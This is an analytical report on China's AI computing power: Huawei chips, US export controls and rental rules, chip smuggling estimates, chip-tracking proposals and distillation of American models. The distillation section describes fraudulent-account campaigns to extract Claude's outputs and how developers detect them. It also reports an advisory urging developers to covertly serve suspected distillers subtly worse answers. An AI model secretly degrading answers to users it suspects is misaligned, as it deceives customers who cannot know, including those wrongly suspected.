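A much bigger data center may be on the way. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* cites a Bloomberg report that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Bloomberg had one unnamed source. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 480,000 H100e. That is more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026, so Z.ai will probably need a long time to fill the site.

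### What abundant electricity can buy

China can supply data centres with power more easily than the United States can. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, contrasts China's surplus of green energy with an ageing American grid that is struggling to support data centres. Nearly 90 data centres are due to be built in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, with little public opposition. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, says Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If those are 16-bit operations, the region has the computing power of about 367,000 H100 chips, a third of Colossus 2's.

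Huawei's chips use more power for the same computing capacity. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while Colossus 2 uses about 0.85, based on the 946 megawatts reported in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Matching Colossus 2's capacity with a data center built like Horinger would take about 2.3 gigawatts. China could probably supply that, and cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run. But the data center would also need almost 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

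### The case that weaker chips are enough

China's dependence on foreign chips is falling. Kumar and Sahu report that its self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from less than 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. IDC's figures show the same share for 2025, with Chinese companies supplying about 1.65 million of the four million AI cards shipped in China. But this is a share of cards, so a weak card counts as much as a strong one. A 910C also counts as Chinese even if its logic dies came from Taiwan and its memory from South Korea.

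Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs to match about 290 H100 equivalents, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72 chips to match about 180. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its large Ascend systems (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each had 384 Ascend 910Cs, together they would have about a quarter of Colossus 2's computing power.

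Huawei's next system is meant to link up to 8,192 chips, but chips in a larger system spend more time waiting for data from each other. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested. Epoch considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but says the company hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well its largest systems work.

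Software can also get more out of weak chips. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips now handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median user waited 0.28 seconds for the first piece of an answer, and the rest arrived at about 138 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a commercial service. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had warned in April that its V4 model would have limited throughput until the second half of the year, when more of these chips were due.

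These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they come from an easy workload. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, leaving fewer than 3,000 new tokens to read per request. The article quotes Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, who argues that domestic chips don't have to match foreign ones individually to compete, and that moving live traffic to them could free more powerful chips for developing the next models.

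Training on Chinese chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan now says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If it is true, China can train large models without Nvidia, though probably at a higher cost.

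Huawei now plans to release its next chip, the Ascend 960, in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). Huawei promises to double performance, but Nvidia's best chips are improving too, and Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. In 2030, Huawei plans to start stacking the logic dies in its AI chips, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. Nvidia expects to do something similar in 2028, with denser dies.

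A government set on dominance could concentrate its chips in one project instead of spreading them across the economy. If Beijing did this with every AI chip Huawei makes in 2026, the project would have about 80% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Other Chinese users would get no new Huawei chips for a year. The project would also soon fall behind unless Beijing kept adding chips, because the record for the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months. Beijing could add foreign chips too, since Nvidia still supplied 55% of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025.

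## Tracking controlled chips that reach a rival anyway

Nvidia supplied more than half of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025, partly because it had designed some chips to stay just within the American rules. Smugglers have also brought better Nvidia chips into the country, and Chinese companies have rented others in data centres abroad. Any estimate of Chinese computing power therefore has to include chips that the controls were meant to keep from China.

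### How a chip control works

The rules first have to define an advanced chip. BIS, which runs the American controls, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

For Nvidia's H100 using 8-bit numbers, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by the length in bits makes different number formats comparable, because a chip typically does half as many operations a second when the numbers are twice as long.

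Sending a chip above the threshold to a restricted country requires a licence from BIS. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" it can approve those that meet its conditions.

BIS also keeps lists of buyers that exporters may not supply without a licence, wherever the buyers are. Huawei has been on the main list, the Entity List, since 2019. A listed company can try to get around the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November, during a trade truce with Beijing, it suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

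Many AI chips go from factories in Taiwan to server makers elsewhere in Asia and never pass through the United States. BIS can still control them under its foreign direct product rule, because practically every advanced chip factory depends on some American technology.

Some of the restrictions apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. This includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the restrictions by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a seller fooled by a convincing front company may not have broken those rules.

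### From the first controls to the H200

The first controls, issued on October 7, 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic as fast as the restricted chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test.

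| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 revision? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The revision also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this limit, a company could have bought many small chips, each under the TPP threshold, and combined them. Weaker data-centre chips now needed a licence if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

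Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both limits. It was slow at arithmetic but could read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than an H100. That made it good for running models, but a rule based on TPP does not account for memory speed.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with free access for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-total ban for China and other adversaries. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

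BIS left the unenforced rule in place for another 18 months, so exporters weren't sure which older requirements still applied. One such requirement, from 2023, covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. In May 2026, BIS had to confirm that those subsidiaries still needed licences, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's briefing.

Policy on the H20 changed faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied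 that its chips had any.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own users to keep barred organisations from getting remote access.

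Beijing then blocked most of the sales itself. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Reports of conditional approvals for a few large companies followed, but by late February Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China and didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

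Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s is some evidence about its intentions. If it expected to need every available chip for a race to superintelligence in the next two years, it would probably have bought as many as it could. Turning them down makes more sense if it wants Huawei to have customers and plans to become self-sufficient over a decade. Beijing would also lose less by refusing them if Chinese companies could get better chips in other ways.

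### Renting chips and the November 2026 rule

For years, Chinese companies that were barred from importing certain chips could still legally use them remotely in other countries. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Shanghai company, INF Tech, that had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta.

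Renting chips abroad is nearly as good as owning them for training, because the customer can download and keep the finished weights. Renting is much worse for running military systems in a war, because the chips stay in another country, where the government or the data-centre operator can cut off access in minutes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally repealed the diffusion rule. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule doesn't ban renting computing power as such, and the bureau will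 decide on licence applications case by case.

"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or roughly 1% of the computing power Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site. The Jakarta chips would exceed it several times over. Morrison Foerster says that data centres count as one if they are networked to work as a unified whole. A company could perhaps still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but it could hardly use them all for one large training run without linking them.

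The licence requirement also applies if a data centre buys chips to serve permitted customers and later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Otherwise, because chips last for years, an operator could buy them to serve a bank in Singapore and rent them to a Chinese developer a month later.

The rule's 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before the rule was published. A data centre that wants to continue doing so must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, or it will "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period does not cover new shipments, though Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day exception for some goods already on their way.

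The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the reporting requirements are met, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company can't. The government can add other countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

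One gap is that commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a website shows its users, are exempt. The same chips can also train language models, and an outsider would struggle to tell which job they were doing. Because a sale within the United States isn't an export, Chinese companies can also build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026).

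The rule still had quick effects. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Some of those projects probably had nothing to do with diversion, so their owners now bear part of the cost of the controls.

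### Estimating how many chips smugglers move

A typical smuggling operation buys servers through a company in a third country that claims it will use them there, then moves them to China, sometimes with false labels or customs papers. Successful smugglers leave few records, so every estimate of the total smuggled depends on assumptions about undiscovered deals.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known early estimate in 2025. It concluded that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers relied largely on press reports about particular deals and sellers, and had to allow for many more that went unreported. The range is so wide that the median deserves little confidence on its own. But 140,000 chips would be a large number, since that many H100s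 can do as much arithmetic as about 940,000 H20s.

Criminal cases offer firmer evidence about individual deals. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) report that the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. Prosecutors still have to prove a charge in court, but some defendants have pleaded guilty, including the Texas company Hao Global and its owner, who exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department announced their pleas on December 8, 2025, the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

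In a larger case, still unproven, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that much of the equipment went on to China, and that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. At roughly $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. If most of them reached China, they would equal a sizeable fraction of the think tank's median estimate for all of 2024, though the sales ran into 2025.

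Court cases can't show the total amount of smuggling, because prosecutors find only some of the smugglers, and perhaps mainly the careless ones. More charges could mean more smuggling or just more investigators.

### The Megaspeed case

The company under most scrutiny is Megaspeed, a cloud-computing firm in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

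Several facts are not in dispute:

- The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible breaches of the export rules.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.
- Also in June, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

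Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

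A separate allegation is that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the evidence so far suggested she was probably an informant rather than a trained spy. Beijing denies that she was a spy, and Reuters could not verify the allegations. Even if true, they don't show where Megaspeed's chips went.

### What the trade statistics can show

Writing for SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues give a much higher estimate of the total leak, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They mainly compare the number of AI chips that leave the factories with the number they can find in data centres outside China. They consistently find more chips leaving than arriving, and infer that many of the missing ones are in China.

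At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a typical figure that includes the rest of the server and some cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would support roughly 1.1 million H100s. If the chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, it would support nearer 1.8 million H100 equivalents. Both totals exceed Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. If the true figure is even half of SemiAnalysis's estimate, estimates of Chinese computing power based on domestic production alone are far too low.

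Much of the evidence is private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. A comparison like this also makes every error look like smuggling, since a chip in a warehouse or an undisclosed American data centre looks the same as one in Shenzhen. Nanos and colleagues therefore also argue from public trade statistics.

The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. The figures differ because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese factory sends a $400,000 server to Malaysia and a dealer there sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore measures servers that reached China through other countries. It also suggests that importers declared many of them to Chinese customs, which is plausible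 because the trade breaks American law but not necessarily Chinese law.

Even modest indirect trade could produce a 75-fold gap if Taiwan ships very little directly. Servers that take an indirect route also aren't necessarily restricted, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to most Chinese companies.

Average prices help identify AI servers in trade data. For Malaysia and Indonesia, the average is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers going to the United States.

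Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If ordinary servers cost P, AI servers cost Q and the average is M, the share of units that are AI servers is

(M − P) / (Q − P).

Ordinary servers could make up most of the units in this trade but very little of its value, depending on how sellers count AI equipment. Suppose ordinary servers cost $15,000, AI servers cost $450,000 and the average unit costs $400,000. Then AI servers are about 89% of the units and more than 99% of the value. If some sellers instead record a whole rack of AI chips as one unit worth $3 million, AI equipment need only be 13% of the units to account for 97% of the value.

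But a server's price doesn't show whether its sale was legal. Some expensive servers may contain chips that the US government had licensed for sale to China, or weaker chips that needed no licence. A high average price for servers entering Malaysia also doesn't prove that they were re-exported, because Malaysia has been building large data centres of its own. Only servers that appear in China's import records have clearly arrived there. Nanos and colleagues overstate the reliability of the public trade data when they call it "infallible".

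Re-exports from the United States are the biggest uncertainty, and Nanos and colleagues believe they are also the largest source. A server made in Taiwan, sold to an American buyer and then sent to China would appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese. Such a shipment could be smuggled, as in the Texas case, or legal, since the H200s that Washington approved for China also had to pass through the United States for testing. Telling the two apart would take licence and shipping records that aren't public.

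SemiAnalysis estimates from the public statistics that this trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that is about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 300 to 400 megawatts. The public data for 2026 account for about a fifth to a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years, re-exports that these figures miss, and SemiAnalysis's private data. The public evidence supports a leak of hundreds of thousands of chips much better than one of more than a million.

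### Nvidia's changed account

For years Nvidia rejected claims of large-scale smuggling. In May 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China.

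*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That could be true even if several customers were diverting chips, so long as Nvidia didn't suspect them.

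The timing in the Megaspeed case is awkward for Huang. According to NPR, he learned of the American investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, but kept selling to the company until June 2025. Whether that was too slow depends on when Nvidia learned each fact. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could help to settle that.

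Nvidia earned money from these sales, so its earlier denials were never strong evidence that smuggling was rare. The new admission is more credible because it goes against the company's interests, but Huang didn't estimate how many chips had reached China. Senators have their own reasons to present the problem as large. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records chairman Tim Scott saying in his opening statement that national security had been jeopardised and was still in danger.

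### Checking where chips are

BIS can inspect a data centre after a sale, but it has few officers to do so. In 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Inspectors also see only what the owner shows them, and dummy servers look much like real ones.

A chip could instead report its own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to be able to do this. Satellite positioning works badly inside data centres and is easy to fake, so most proposals rely on the speed of light.

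A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the time this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most

100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A dummy server would fail the test because it doesn't have the chip's key.

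A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, since a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. A chip with no internet connection can't reply, and some legitimate owners keep their systems offline for security. The check is therefore most useful for choosing which data centres to inspect. Smugglers could also try to extract the keys and use them to reply from a computer in the right place, so the keys need strong protection. The check also can't recover chips that are already in China.

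The equipment would probably be cheap compared with the chips. Someone would have to run trusted servers near the world's data centres, and engineers would have to make sure that the new feature didn't give hackers a way in. Lost sales could cost much more. Beijing's complaint about backdoors in the H20 followed American proposals for chip tracking, and customers in other countries may also dislike hardware that a foreign government can track. Some might buy Chinese chips instead.

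Nvidia has built a milder version, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators helps to detect and prevent smuggling. Installation was optional when Nvidia announced the software in December 2025. An honest operator can use it to prove that its chips haven't moved, but a smuggler would not install it. It would be more useful if Nvidia sold only to customers who ran it, or if BIS made running it a condition of a licence.

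Location checks do not prevent remote access, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is. Enforcing the November rule requires data-centre operators to find out who their customers are and who owns them, and a Chinese developer can rent through a front company, as a smuggler can when buying chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over the rentals themselves. Stricter identity checks would slow business and raise costs for every cloud provider and its customers, the great majority of whom have nothing to do with China.

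## Tracing capabilities copied from existing models

A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips can still draw on the work of developers that have them. It can train its model on a stronger model's answers, download a free model, steal the weights of a closed one, or learn from rivals' papers and former employees. American chip controls do little to stop this directly. They don't cover even large-scale unauthorised copying of a model's answers, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

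### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects questions or tasks, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. Training then works as it does on any other text, with the teacher's answer as the text to predict. If the answer has N tokens and the student gives the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, training reduces the loss

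L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A student model's loss is 0.69 if it gives every token of the teacher's answer a 50% chance, and 0.11 if it gives each token a 90% chance.

In the original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model assigned to every possible token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of closed models can't do this, because the developers don't reveal those probabilities. Their student models can therefore learn only from the finished text.

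*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example of such copying. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. OpenAI's chips had to generate each answer only once, and the researchers could reuse the answers as often as they liked.

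The teacher can also invent new training tasks, clean data and grade the student's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Good grading is valuable in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success.

How much a student retains depends on its size and the subject. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller Qwen models, with these scores from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026):

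| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | AIME (harder competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97% | 80% | 72% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 93% | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 84% | 29% | 34% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 achieved most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA, where a guess is right a quarter of the time. DeepSeek also had full access to R1, including the step-by-step reasoning that American developers usually hide in their own models.

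Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation could narrow their disadvantage but probably not remove it. The main obstacle is reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes to the new model's own attempts at problems. Lambert points out that another model's attempts can't replace these.

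### The American accusations and China's defence

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and said that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic gave numbers eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million, through almost 25,000 accounts, according to a letter seen by Reuters. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals:

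| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of worked examples to refine its Olmo 3 model. He considers the combined amount for Moonshot and MiniMax large enough to improve a model meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's amount negligible. The comparable dataset for DeepSeek-R1 was 6.4 billion tokens, and CNAS claims that even a third of the February total would exceed it by "orders of magnitude". By CNAS's own figures, a third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than the R1 dataset.

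Developers look for signs of distillation in the content of requests, the identity behind each account, the network requests come from and behaviour over time. A request for careful data analysis is ordinary on its own but suspicious when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of nearly identical ones. Anthropic says it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also caught MiniMax during a campaign, in which MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

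Developers may not detect copying by the many customers who use Claude or GPT through cloud companies. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share those customers' requests with the model's developer. The true totals may therefore be higher than the published ones. Outsiders also can't check the attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling U.S. AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok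 models since at least late 2024.

The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The timing also weakens the agencies' case. SecureWorld reports that they linked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 to a campaign against models that included Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before any of those three models came out, so the three could only have helped with later versions.

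The agencies also advised American developers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that any customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Beijing also accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation.

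Part of this defence is sound. Distillation is common and generally legal, and American developers are themselves being sued for training on other people's work without permission. But using fraudulent accounts is not a standard research technique, so the defence doesn't answer that complaint.

Some of the users are military. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that Reuters reviewed. In one, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to work inside military networks. This shows that the army can turn a commercial model's answers into a private tool, but not that the tool worked well. GPT-3.5 was also far from the frontier by then.

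### How much of the gap distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and algorithms.

Nobody can directly measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. According to CNAS, an analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and would need data that the developers keep secret. CNAS argues that competent companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That is probably true, but queries are cheap compared with chips, so distillation could be worthwhile without being the main source of progress.

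Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field and needs good examples to start from. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that it matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also doubts the agencies' claim that Anthropic's Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3, because Fable 5 probably came too late. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI developer, likewise describes distillation as useful but far from the primary driver of Chinese progress. The technology blog Interconnected predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, and that it would most hurt independent labs that lack the data of a company like ByteDance.

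The sceptics have the better case. DeepSeek had only about 1% as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax did, yet it had the best Chinese model in December 2025 by Epoch's scores. This is only modest evidence, because DeepSeek may have copied other American models more heavily. But even if copying reduces the compute needed several-fold, as Epoch's higher estimate suggests, Chinese engineers still have a great deal to do themselves.

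### Whether copied models are weak where the teacher refuses

If Chinese models learn mainly from American ones, they should be weakest on subjects the American models refuse to discuss, because a refusal leaves nothing to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible explanation for K3's results in a joint British and American test of exploiting software flaws. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models scored 76%. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the test measured skills that ordinary customers can hardly access.

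The result fits the hypothesis, but K3 is also far behind on subjects that nobody refuses to discuss, such as the hardest FrontierMath problems. Lambert mentions a physics benchmark on which American labs are also far ahead.

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro allow a closer comparison because CAISI ran every test on the same two models. The table shows their scores as odds of success.

| Test | Would American models normally refuse? | GPT-5.5's odds, as a multiple of V4 Pro's |
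|---|---|---:|
| Hacking puzzles | Sometimes | 5.2 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | No | 4.5 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 4.4 |

The gap is slightly wider for hacking, but not by enough to show that refusals caused it. The time lag is no stronger evidence, because the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking is not much longer than open models' general lag. A simpler explanation is that Chinese models are weaker at most hard, unfamiliar tasks.

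A better test would compare a student model with its known teacher on allowed and forbidden subjects of equal difficulty. Refusals offer limited protection. K3 was worse than the American models at writing exploits, but it did not refuse to help with them.

### Downloading open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of its abilities at once. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Epoch AI, where they work, had put the lag at three months in October 2025.

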